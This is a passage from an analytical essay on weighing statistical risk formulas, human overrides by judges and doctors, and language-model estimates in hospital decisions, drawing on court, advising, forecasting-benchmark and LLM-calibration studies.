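Many of the facts that tempt people to override the formula could instead be added to it. *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) argues that clinicians have information that frequency tables can't capture, but that a mechanical rule should make the final decision. In one study, Dana and Thomas built formulas using only clinicians' speculations, and these did well against formulas fitted to data. In another, people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgements.

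The pathologists' slide ratings worked the same way. The hospital already treats the 40% as an input. It could also ask the language model to rate confusion, breathing trouble and the family's concern separately, and let the formula weight those ratings. The doctor could tick a box when she thinks a patient is worse than the numbers indicate, and the hospital could learn from past cases how much the tick should count. If the tick adds little to the prediction, the formula will give it little weight, so nobody has to judge the doctor's instinct in advance.

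Each new input needs more past cases, but the hospital can start before it has them. Kuncel and colleagues point out that the first weights can come from published research or the pooled opinion of several experts.

This approach doesn't work for very rare facts. If a tenfold overdose happens once in 5,000 patients, the hospital will never have enough cases to fit a weight for it. The hospital therefore still needs overrides, but only for facts that are strong evidence and too rare to include in the formula.

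### Overrides in court

Most of the evidence on real overrides comes from criminal courts, where judges see a risk score and can disregard it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions about these scores: whether the score predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A score can predict better than a judge and still not improve judges' decisions if they disregard it in the wrong cases.

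The first randomised field trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors, in 1,891 cases. When judges saw the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made wrong decisions about as often as when they didn't see it. In that court, always following the recommendations would have led to more wrong decisions than the judges made, because too many of the recommendations were for cash bail.

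*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied the overrides of individual judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, and by law could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A strict judge releases fewer people and so sees less misconduct, whether or not she predicts well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate of those people with that of the 70% whom the algorithm rated safest.

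Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so similar defendants came before stricter and more lenient judges. Angelova and colleagues used this variation to estimate the missing outcomes.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. That is only about six of the 62 judges, but Angelova and colleagues allowed for sampling error and found similar results under several other assumptions.

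The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Both groups of judges had about the same years of experience, although fewer of the good judges had worked in law enforcement. So a hospital can't tell which doctors' overrides are worth having by counting overrides or years of service.

The difference came from how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to the aggravating facts in the court's report. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent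 crime while on release.

A hospital can check overrides more easily than a court can, because it can find out what happened to the patients it sent home as well as those it kept. It could require a short written reason for each override and compare the doctor's estimate with the formula's once the outcome is known. With 50 overrides, the margin of error on a doctor's success rate would be about 14 points either way, so it would take years to tell most doctors' success rates apart. Pooling the results by type of reason would be quicker and would show which reasons should be added to the formula.

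### When judges have other aims

People may also override a score because they have a different aim, rather than because they disagree with its prediction. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied criminal sentencing in Virginia, which introduced a risk score in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges changed their sentences in response, but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other objectives. The score did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

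Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the departures were related to defendants' age, marital status, employment and race. Black defendants got longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which looks more like bias than a legitimate aim. In a simulation, following the recommendations every time would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much imprisonment a society will accept to prevent a crime, which can't be determined by measuring accuracy.

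Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and searched for simple rules that reproduced each magistrate's decisions. For each magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of the rules that worked well. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these unusual decisions, and every one involved a data error, charges outside the county, or case details missing from the data.

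Facts like these could justify an override, but Manchanda and colleagues did not test whether the decisions were right. They also found that people use discretion unevenly. When they matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same decision 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

### College advisers

Meehl's argument covers only predictions, and someone still has to decide what to do about them. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,037 students at Georgia State University. About half got specially trained advisers who used an early-warning system to find students at risk of dropping out, held regular meetings and reviewed the students' degree plans. The students with these advisers had an average grade 0.16 points higher after four years, and more of them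 had graduated after six.

Schechtman and colleagues tested whether the advisers used anything that an algorithm could not have known. In 5,269 meetings, the advisers had recorded what they did from a list of 20 actions, such as suggesting a change of timetable. The researchers compared students who looked the same in the university's data. If advisers chose an action only from that data, or at random, it should be unrelated to how those students later did. Five kinds of action were related to later outcomes, and they made up about two thirds of everything the advisers did. The advisers' notes mentioned money trouble, career plans and personal circumstances.

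The five results are more than luck would usually produce, since 20 tests at the 5% level would give about one false positive. But they don't prove that the advisers chose well. The advice may have changed the students' results, or the advisers may have spotted students in trouble and given them useless help. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records like these can't settle the question. Georgia State was also the only one of the trial's eleven institutions to show significant benefits, though the others used the same software and procedures.

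### Discretion for reasons other than accuracy

Some arguments for letting people override a formula would hold even if people predicted no better than the formula. Manchanda and colleagues argue that those being judged need recourse, meaning someone they can tell about errors in their data and who can change the result. A formula with a false conviction in its input will repeat the error every time, and errors in criminal records are common.

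Recht also worries that practitioners who always defer to an app may lose their expertise, and that the dull work of following rules makes them complacent. This would eventually reduce accuracy, because a doctor who no longer examines patients closely will miss the rare overdose that justifies an override. He argues that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no score includes, and that people who aren't bureaucrats should be careful about which discretion they remove.

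Discretion has drawbacks besides lost accuracy. Two similar defendants in Harris County may get different decisions because they appeared before different magistrates, and neither can find out what rule applied. By contrast, Oregon's psychology department published its admissions formula, along with the chances of admission at different scores. Some people called this dehumanising, but the department thought it more honest, because applicants with no chance could avoid the fee and the disappointment.

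Doctors can keep their discretion over the decision without changing the estimate. Suppose the patient understands the risk and wants to go home because a relative is dying there. That doesn't make deterioration less likely, so the doctor should leave the estimate at 48% and record the patient's wish as her reason for the discharge. If she lowers the estimate to justify the decision, the hospital's records will treat a choice about values as a prediction, and the error will affect the next formula fitted to those records.

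## How good language models are as judges of a case

How much weight the classifier deserves depends on how well the language model judges cases. Researchers have tested language models most thoroughly on public events such as elections and interest-rate decisions, where the best systems now roughly match leading human forecasters. In tests on coded hospital records, language models have done worse than ordinary statistical models.

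### Forecasts of public events

ForecastBench is a running test of forecasts by language models and people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and releases new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half are based on public statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. All the questions are about future events, so no model can have learned the answers in training. In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the test, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) clearly beat every language model. The best models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well as the median forecast from a survey of the general public.

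By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. An entry from the company Cassi AI was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model turn their reasoning into a final number.

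The institute also tested whether the leading entries differed from the superforecasters overall. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The figure was between 14% and 16% for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. A small test can miss a real difference, so the two sides may still differ in accuracy. The institute described the results as more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI being ahead.

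Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating. The models have improved since then, but the human score has not changed. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and the company cites a randomised trial in which teams beat individuals. In the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters added that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by luck.

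The institute had warned that the comparison gets less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December.

### Professionals against bots

FutureEval, a test run by the forecasting site Metaculus, avoids several of these problems. Metaculus pays ten professional forecasters (Pros) to answer new questions each season. It gives them three days per question and lets them read and discuss each other's forecasts, which it hides from the bots. To choose a bot team, it ranks all the bots on a separate set of questions and takes the top ten, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used to score it. The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

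*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average score of −0.26 for the ten best bots against the Pros, where zero is a tie and a negative score means that the Pros did better. On a question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability to the Pros'. If the Pros had put 70% on what happened, a score of −0.26 would mean that the bots put 69.8% on it. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time.

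The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, so most of their improvement came within a year. The spring result had a 95% range from −4.87 to 2.37, which rules out a large lead for either side. Good Judgment had said that Metaculus's Pros beat the models "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, but that was no longer true in 2026. The best individual Pros still have an edge over the best individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, although Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

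A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which is like giving 62% to an outcome the Pros gave 70%. The median of a large group is close to the forecast of a typical member, and the typical bot is much worse than the best ten. In the spring, the two best bots together beat the best one alone, teams of up to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. A hospital that polled many language models without checking their records could get a worse estimate than from a few good ones, whichever pooling rule it used.

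A model's settings also affect how well it does. In the spring, Metaculus gave many models the same prompt. GPT-5.1 scored 11.32 against the other models when it was set to reason at length and 4.56 at its standard setting. Longer reasoning helped in all eight pairs that Metaculus compared. If the hospital tests its language model at one setting and uses it at another, it will learn little from the test.

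### How much of this carries over to patients

The systems that match the best human forecasters have had a good deal of extra engineering. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind them. De Neufville, who has been working with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks the main advantage of these systems is research. He writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do analysis in half an hour that would take him a week, and that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. But the hospital's model has only the notes and the family's account, because nothing on the internet describes how the patient has been since Tuesday.

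To decide whether to send the patient home, the doctor needs to know how likely the patient is to deteriorate at home and how likely in the ward. These are conditional forecasts, or forecasts of what will happen if something else does. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that models were still worse than top superforecasters.

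Forecasters can also do badly as a group. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. He lists this among their repeated underestimates of AI progress. A language model that matches the best human forecasters deserves less weight in fields where those forecasters are unreliable.

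### What a model adds to a number it is given

ForecastBench creates its question set ten days before forecasts are due, and for each market question it gives entrants the market price from that day. An entrant can do well by copying this price without knowing anything about the event. Good Judgment cited an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

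That correlation suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will agree closely with the market on those. A better test compares the forecaster's accuracy with that of the price.

*The Copier Line*, an August 2026 forum post signed only "Dominus", does this using 423,396 forecasts on settled questions. Dominus published the method and code, so others can check the figures. The post uses ForecastBench's own scale, the Brier Index, which is calculated by subtracting the square root of the Brier score from 1 and multiplying by 100. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100 (Good Judgment, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*). The last column below converts the index back to Brier scores.

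| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters' median, July 2024 | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's best entry | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Seeing the market price raised the baseline models' index by more than 16 points. They would have scored even higher by copying the price unchanged, so on average their own reasoning made their forecasts less accurate than the price. A reader who saw only the score of 68.1 might credit the models with the market's skill. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than copying the price would have.

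Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts were significantly worse than the market, and that none was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The test uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the forecasters' prompt, although the post's introduction says they lost to the price they were given. The 204 entries are a fairer measure of how many added nothing.

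Cassi's entry and the superforecasters each beat even the more recent market price when tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. But the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 settled questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

We can't tell from the post whether a forecast close to the price was copied from it or came from independent research that reached the same conclusion. The comparison with and without the price covers only the baseline models that ForecastBench runs itself. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, these models get a simple prompt, which in some versions asks them to write out their reasoning first. They lack the tools of the specialised systems, so the 51.5 doesn't measure how well a model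 that can search the news would do without the price.

Other evidence is mixed. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), self-published by Vaticinus Research, reports that the leading models added almost nothing to the market price over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that larger models did no better. But Alur and colleagues' system, which searches the news, did improve on the market price when they combined the two on their harder questions. Together, these results suggest that a model that only reasons about the price adds very little to it, and that finding facts of its own helps.

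The hospital can work out the Brier score it would get from the flag alone. If it assigns a 32% probability to every patient the balanced classifier flags and 12% to every other patient, the score is 0.150, against 0.160 for the base rate. Suppose the hospital shows the flag to its language model, and the model's estimates then score 0.149. That is 0.011 better than the base rate, but 0.010 of the improvement comes from the flag and only 0.001 from the model.

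### Language models against statistical models on hospital records

In Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, 15 language models competed with six kinds of statistical model at predicting what would happen to intensive-care patients in Boston. The statistical models included logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. The language models were:

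- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4
- Google's Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash
- DeepSeek V3 and R1
- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B
- three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3

Every model used the same coded facts, such as age, diagnoses, drugs, vital signs and laboratory results. In the main test, the language models received each patient's record rewritten as a readable paragraph. The table gives the AUC for four of the seven outcomes.

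| Outcome | Base rate | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Sepsis | 47% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.69 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Stay of more than 14 days | 29% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.71 (Gemini Pro) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 14% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.52 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

The last column favors the language models, because it shows the best of 15, chosen after the results were in. Even so, none of them had a higher AUC than the best statistical model on any of the outcomes. Wang, You and colleagues ran the statistical models with their default settings, so tuning them might have widened the gap. Showing the language models a few worked examples helped more often than the other prompting methods tested, but the gains were small.

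On readmission, 13 of the 15 language models had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. One possible reason is that patients who die in hospital can't be readmitted. If the test included those patients, a model that gave the sickest patients the highest risk would often rank patients who died above patients who were readmitted. A statistical model would learn from past records that patients who died weren't readmitted.

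The language models in this test all date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the measured gap is probably out of date. But better reasoning may not fully make up for the statistical models' training on thousands of other patients from the same hospital, with known outcomes. The language models had only general medical knowledge. They also read only what the statistical models had read, so they could not use a nurse's remark or a relative's worry. If a hospital's notes do little more than repeat the vital signs, this comparison applies, and the statistical model should get most of the weight.

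### Using the language model to extract facts

A hospital can also have the language model read the text and leave the prediction to a statistical model. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes such a system for children with suspected appendicitis. The language model reads a note and fills in a fixed list of facts, such as temperature, white blood cell count and whether the pain has moved. A program checks that each value is possible. If the language model has misread 38.5°C as 385°C, the program marks the temperature as missing. The statistical model, XGBoost, can handle missing values and computes the risk of appendicitis from the rest. The check can't catch a plausible mistake, such as 37.5°C in place of 38.5°C.

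Bateni and Abdolali tested their extraction system on children from two German hospitals and compared it with language models that diagnosed directly from the same notes. Their system had the best overall accuracy at both hospitals and missed fewer cases of appendicitis. When they shuffled the sentences in the notes, the models that diagnosed directly became much less accurate, while the extraction system stayed fairly stable. A hospital should be wary of an estimate that depends on the order of the sentences, and it can check for this by shuffling its own notes.

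Two features of the test make the result less convincing. Bateni and Abdolali had no real notes, so they generated them from the children's coded records, and the notes therefore held nothing beyond those records for a reader to notice. The extracted facts also include how long the child stayed in hospital. Nobody knows that at the time of diagnosis, and children who have an operation may well stay longer than those who go home with a stomach ache. If XGBoost used it, some of the system's accuracy came from information that a doctor wouldn't have had.

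Extraction also helps only with facts that the statistical model uses as inputs. If the hospital's classifier uses only vital signs, a language model that copies them out of the notes adds nothing, because the monitors have already recorded them. For extraction to help, the hospital would have to add variables such as confusion or the family's concern and refit the classifier on past patients.

### Where the notes are likely to add something

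The language model can pick up observations that never reach the coded fields. It can also help when a case involves a fact too rare for the classifier to have learned from, such as an unusual drug interaction, or a kind of patient for whom the hospital has few past cases. It is least likely to help when the outcome is common, thousands of coded cases exist, and the notes mostly repeat the monitor's readings.

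To test whether the language model gets anything useful from the notes and the family's account, the hospital can give it two versions of each past case, one with only the coded facts that the classifier uses and one that adds this text. If the model's estimates are no better with the longer version, the text isn't adding anything the model can use. If they are better, the hospital still needs to check that they improve on the classifier. It can fit one formula with the classifier's prediction alone and another with both the prediction and the language model's estimate, then compare their Brier scores on patients that neither formula was fitted to.

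### Testing on past patients without leaks

The notes may reveal the outcome even if they are cut off at the time of the decision. A doctor may have edited a note the next morning, and staff usually assign diagnosis codes after the patient has left. The hospital should select entries by when they were written, not by the time they describe, and use the first version of any edited note. It should also remove fields that only exist once the stay is over, such as length of stay or discharge ward. A language model might use these clues without mentioning them, so reading its explanations isn't a reliable way to detect this.

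It should also include every patient who faced the same decision during a chosen period. If staff pick the cases from memory, they will tend to pick dramatic ones, and the base rate will be wrong.

The safest method, which ForecastBench uses, is to ask about outcomes that don't exist yet. For a few months, a hospital could have the language model estimate each new patient's risk, hide the estimates from everyone on the ward, and record what happens to the patients. The model couldn't have seen the outcomes already, and its estimates couldn't influence care, as a nurse's urgency rating may have done in Rome. The hospital could also store a second estimate, made after the model sees the flag, to test whether the language model does better than copying the flag.

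Such a trial doesn't have to be very large. Suppose reading the notes correctly raises the estimate from 20% to 30% for half the patients and lowers it to 10% for the other half. This lowers the average Brier score by 0.01. The gain for a single patient has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so it takes about 230 patients to bring the margin of error down to 0.01. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the hospital would need about 470. If the notes typically moved the estimate by only five points, the gain would be a quarter as large and the hospital would need about four times as many patients.

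## When a language model does the combining

Hospital software that uses a language model to read the notes can also give the model the classifier's flag. The prompt then contains the notes, the family's account and a line such as "the classifier flagged this patient", and the model's answer becomes the final estimate. This is the easiest combining method to build because nobody has to fit weights.

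### What a correct combiner would do

A correct combiner would reach 40% from the notes and then add the flag's 0.62 in log-odds to reach 55%, or half of that to reach 48% if the notes already contained half of the flag's evidence. The hospital can't watch a language model do this inside a single answer, but it can vary the prompt and see how the estimate changes. If the model combines correctly:

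- The flag moves the log-odds by the same amount for a patient at 10% as for a patient at 80%, as long as it overlaps equally with their notes.
- Putting the flag before the notes instead of after them changes nothing.
- Mentioning the flag twice has the same effect as mentioning it once.
- A warning with 65% sensitivity and specificity counts the same whether it comes from an algorithm or a nurse, again at equal overlap.

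Researchers have tested language models on versions of all four.

### Experts and algorithms

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested whether language models treat a source differently when it is labelled a human expert rather than an algorithm. They ran their main experiments in mid-2024 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and four Llama 3 and 3.1 models. First they asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or driving a truck. All eight models rated the expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

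Then they showed the models ten past cases, with the expert's prediction, the algorithm's prediction and the real outcome of each, and told them to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, but the same models now favoured it, betting on it in 70% of the trials about students' results. When the human expert was the better predictor, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time and the larger ones about 26%. The models showed no consistent preference between two algorithms called A and B, so the labels "expert" and "algorithm" probably caused the bias.

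Most of this had changed by January 2026, when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models. The average ratings for experts and algorithms were close to equal, although the models rated the algorithm higher more often than not. In the bets, when the human expert was better, the smaller models chose the expert about 93% of the time, up from about 31%. The models still leaned towards the algorithm, but the lean was just small enough that it could have been due to chance.

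The hospital's problem is harder than this bet because the model has to use both predictors' evidence instead of picking one and discarding the other's. Ten cases are also too few to judge a modest classifier, since one that is right 65% of the time gets five or fewer right in about a quarter of such samples. A prompt should therefore give the error table from a large test instead of a handful of examples.

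### How much of its own view a model keeps

Kawada and Kellis measured what happens to a model's own view when someone else's answer arrives. They tested twelve models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one of their examples the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. They first measured how probable the model found each possible answer with no outside help. Then they showed it an answer and measured again. For any two answers, they found that:

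log-odds afterwards = *w* × log-odds before + push from the outside answer

A consistent reasoner keeps *w* at 1. On arithmetic, the weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, so every model gave up part of its own view merely because it had seen another answer. On word problems, logic puzzles and physics, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.69.

If the hospital's language model kept a weight of 0.4 on its own reading but adjusted for the flag by exactly the right amount, its answers would be wrong in the following ways.

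| Estimate from the notes | Correct estimate after a flag | Estimate if *w* is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 44% |
| 40% | 55% | 61% |
| 90% | 94% | 82% |

The error is small for the patient at 40%, because that estimate is close to 50%. It is large for the patient at 10%, whose reassuring notes would hardly count. For the patient at 90%, a warning would lower the estimate.

The weight a model gave its own view also depended on how the answer arrived. It was 0.30 to 0.85 when a user stated the answer and 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool returned it, and all nine models in the arithmetic tests gave their own view less weight with the tool. The small Gemma 4 E4B had a weight of 0.00 with the tool, so its earlier preference made no difference. Software would normally pass on a classifier's flag as a tool's output, so the hospital should expect weights at the low end. Models also accepted a wrong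 number more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", typically by 18 percentage points. Both phrases are only text, so anyone who can write in the notes can make a model more likely to accept a guess by attributing it to a calculator.

The order of the messages also mattered. The law implies that each new message reduces the weight left by the earlier ones, so if the model's own reading has a weight of 0.4 after one message, it has 0.16 after two and 0.06 after three. If the prompt gave the flag, an early warning score and a nurse's rating one after another, the model's reading of the notes would have almost no influence. Tests with two messages confirmed that later messages count for more and that a second agreeing message adds less than the first, though in most models the loss was smaller than the law predicted. The models largely ignored an exact repeat,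 as they should.

Better models can lose more from seeing a wrong answer, because they solve more problems alone. On problems a model almost never solved alone, seeing a wrong answer close to the truth raised its success rate from 0.4% to 16%. On problems it usually solved, the same kind of wrong answer cut its success rate from 76% to 22%. Models were also most easily misled by their own typical mistakes. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. So a classifier that tends to be wrong about the same patients as the language model would be especially harmful.

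### Adopting answers it had judged wrong

Telling the language model to check the flag against the notes may not be enough of a safeguard. Kawada and Kellis tested models on logic puzzles in which a solution must satisfy a long list of conditions, so checking a solution is easy but finding one is hard. In one prompt, they asked a model whether a proposed solution was valid. In another, they gave it the same proposal and asked it to solve the puzzle. The twelve models adopted between 93% and 100% of the invalid proposals that they had judged invalid. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid proposal when asked for a solution, although it rejected all of them when asked to judge them.

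The pattern held in physics and molecular biology. In 13 of the 18 model-task pairs with enough data, the model adopted more than 80% of the wrong answers it had rejected.

The judging and the solving took place in separate conversations, so the model giving the answer could not see its earlier verdict. So a model that can check an answer may not do so when it is given one. Most of the models barely worked on the problem, and on the physics and biology tasks ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 tokens (word fragments) or fewer of the 4,096 allowed. Gemma 4 31B, the exception, adopted 45% of the wrong answers when it wrote least and 21% when it wrote most.

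These were synthetic problems with exact answers, and the models were much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. The strongest models do far better when every number they need is in the prompt.

### Counting reports that are right 65% of the time

Shao and colleagues gave models the kind of evidence a 65% classifier provides. Each prompt included a starting probability of 25%, 50% or 75% and six reports, three from each of two sources, with each report right 65% of the time. It also included how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another, so the researchers could calculate the single correct answer for each of the 2,976 cases.

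Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct answer in all but one or two cases. The two cheaper models, which answered with extended reasoning switched off, made opposite mistakes. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight. It counted three copies of the same report as about 2.9 reports, when they should count as one. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, and in 53% of its answers it returned the starting probability. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, counted three copies as 3.4 and 5.5 reports, respectively.

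Many developers try to prevent double counting by telling the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. That rule is right when the later reports are copies, but it discards useful evidence when they aren't. If the starting probability is 50% and all six reports are "yes", the rule gives 78%, while the right answer for independent reports is 98%.

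| Model | Without the instruction | Effect on error, independent reports | Effect on error, copied reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Almost exact | +0.044 (worse) | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Almost exact | +0.044 (worse) | None |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Counts too much | +0.030 (worse) | −0.030 (better) |
| GPT-6 Luna | Counts too little | −0.014 (better) | −0.003 (may be chance) |

Error here means the average squared distance from the correct probability, which is also how much mistakes add to the Brier score on average. With independent reports, even a perfect combiner would have a Brier score of 0.133, so the instruction made the two best models a third worse. They followed it exactly, so they took on its flaw. Haiku also followed it, but this helped only where Haiku had been overcounting. Luna mostly didn't follow it, but the instruction moved some of its answers away from the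 starting probability and towards the truth.

A gentler note said that copies add nothing and warned against both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm and brought very small gains.

Opus and Sol matched the full-information answer in all 998 cases when the prompt gave the dependence in numbers. When the prompt described it only in words, such as one of four levels from weak to strong, Opus matched in 319 cases and Sol in 435. They could hardly have matched every time without the numbers, and they still gave more weight to agreement when dependence was weaker. But a hospital usually knows no more about the dependence than a verbal description like this would tell it.

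When the prompt told Haiku to return only the answer, its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998, though part of that drop could reflect a change in the model between the two runs. Hospital software that needs a bare number for a database field might well give this instruction.

Shao and colleagues tested whether models can do the arithmetic when someone supplies the numbers, and Kawada and Kellis tested what happens to a view the model formed itself. The hospital needs a strong model to read real notes, form its own view and do the arithmetic, and neither study tested that combination.

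### "Someone said that"

Wording can also change how much weight a model gives a fact. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short scene and a statement about it, asked how likely the statement was, and then added one sentence that made it more or less likely. In Jhang's example, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest rain until we hear of a water-splashing festival nearby. Half the prompts introduced the new fact with "Here is something else you learned", and the other half with "Someone said that".

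The 15 set-ups included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and several small open models. All moved their estimates in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. Adding "Someone said that" to the fact reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 set-ups. The reduction for gpt-oss-120b was too small to establish, and Qwen3.5-4B moved slightly more with the phrase added. In several set-ups the hearsay version also made estimates move the wrong way more often, so the models weren't just discounting the fact by a fixed share.

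Hearsay deserves less weight than an established fact, and Jhang doesn't claim to know how much less, because the material records only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate. But the classifier's flag is the same evidence whether the prompt reports it directly or quotes a nurse who mentioned the alert. The flag should move the estimate for the patient at 40% by 8 to 15 points, so a wording effect of up to 9 points could cancel much of that change.

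Jhang also tried asking models for five estimates with a weight for each, then taking the weighted average. Answers of 5% or less and 95% or more became rarer in every set-up, by 7 to 39 percentage points. This helps a formula, because an estimate of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds and no later evidence can move it. But some models then responded less to new facts, by up to 14 points, while others hardly changed.

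### Supervising models against a plain average

Alur and colleagues, whose system forecasts news events, tried three ways of having a language model merge ten forecasts of the same question. In the first, the model picked the forecast it judged best. In the second, it read all ten with their reasoning and wrote a new one. In the third, it listed the points on which the forecasts disagreed, searched the news to settle them, and then proposed an update and a confidence level. The system used that update only when the confidence was high and otherwise kept the plain average.

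| How the ten forecasts became one | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best one | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes a new one | 0.1168 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| A model looks up the disputed facts, with the average as the default | 0.1125 |

The models that only read the forecasts did worse than the average, and Alur and colleagues report that these models gave too much weight to outliers. The model that beat the average had new facts. Its lead was 0.0015, about a third of the improvement from a single forecast to the average, and on 498 questions that might be luck.

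In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd. This improved the models' forecasts, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate. Both models are now long out of date.

### Editing a statistical forecast

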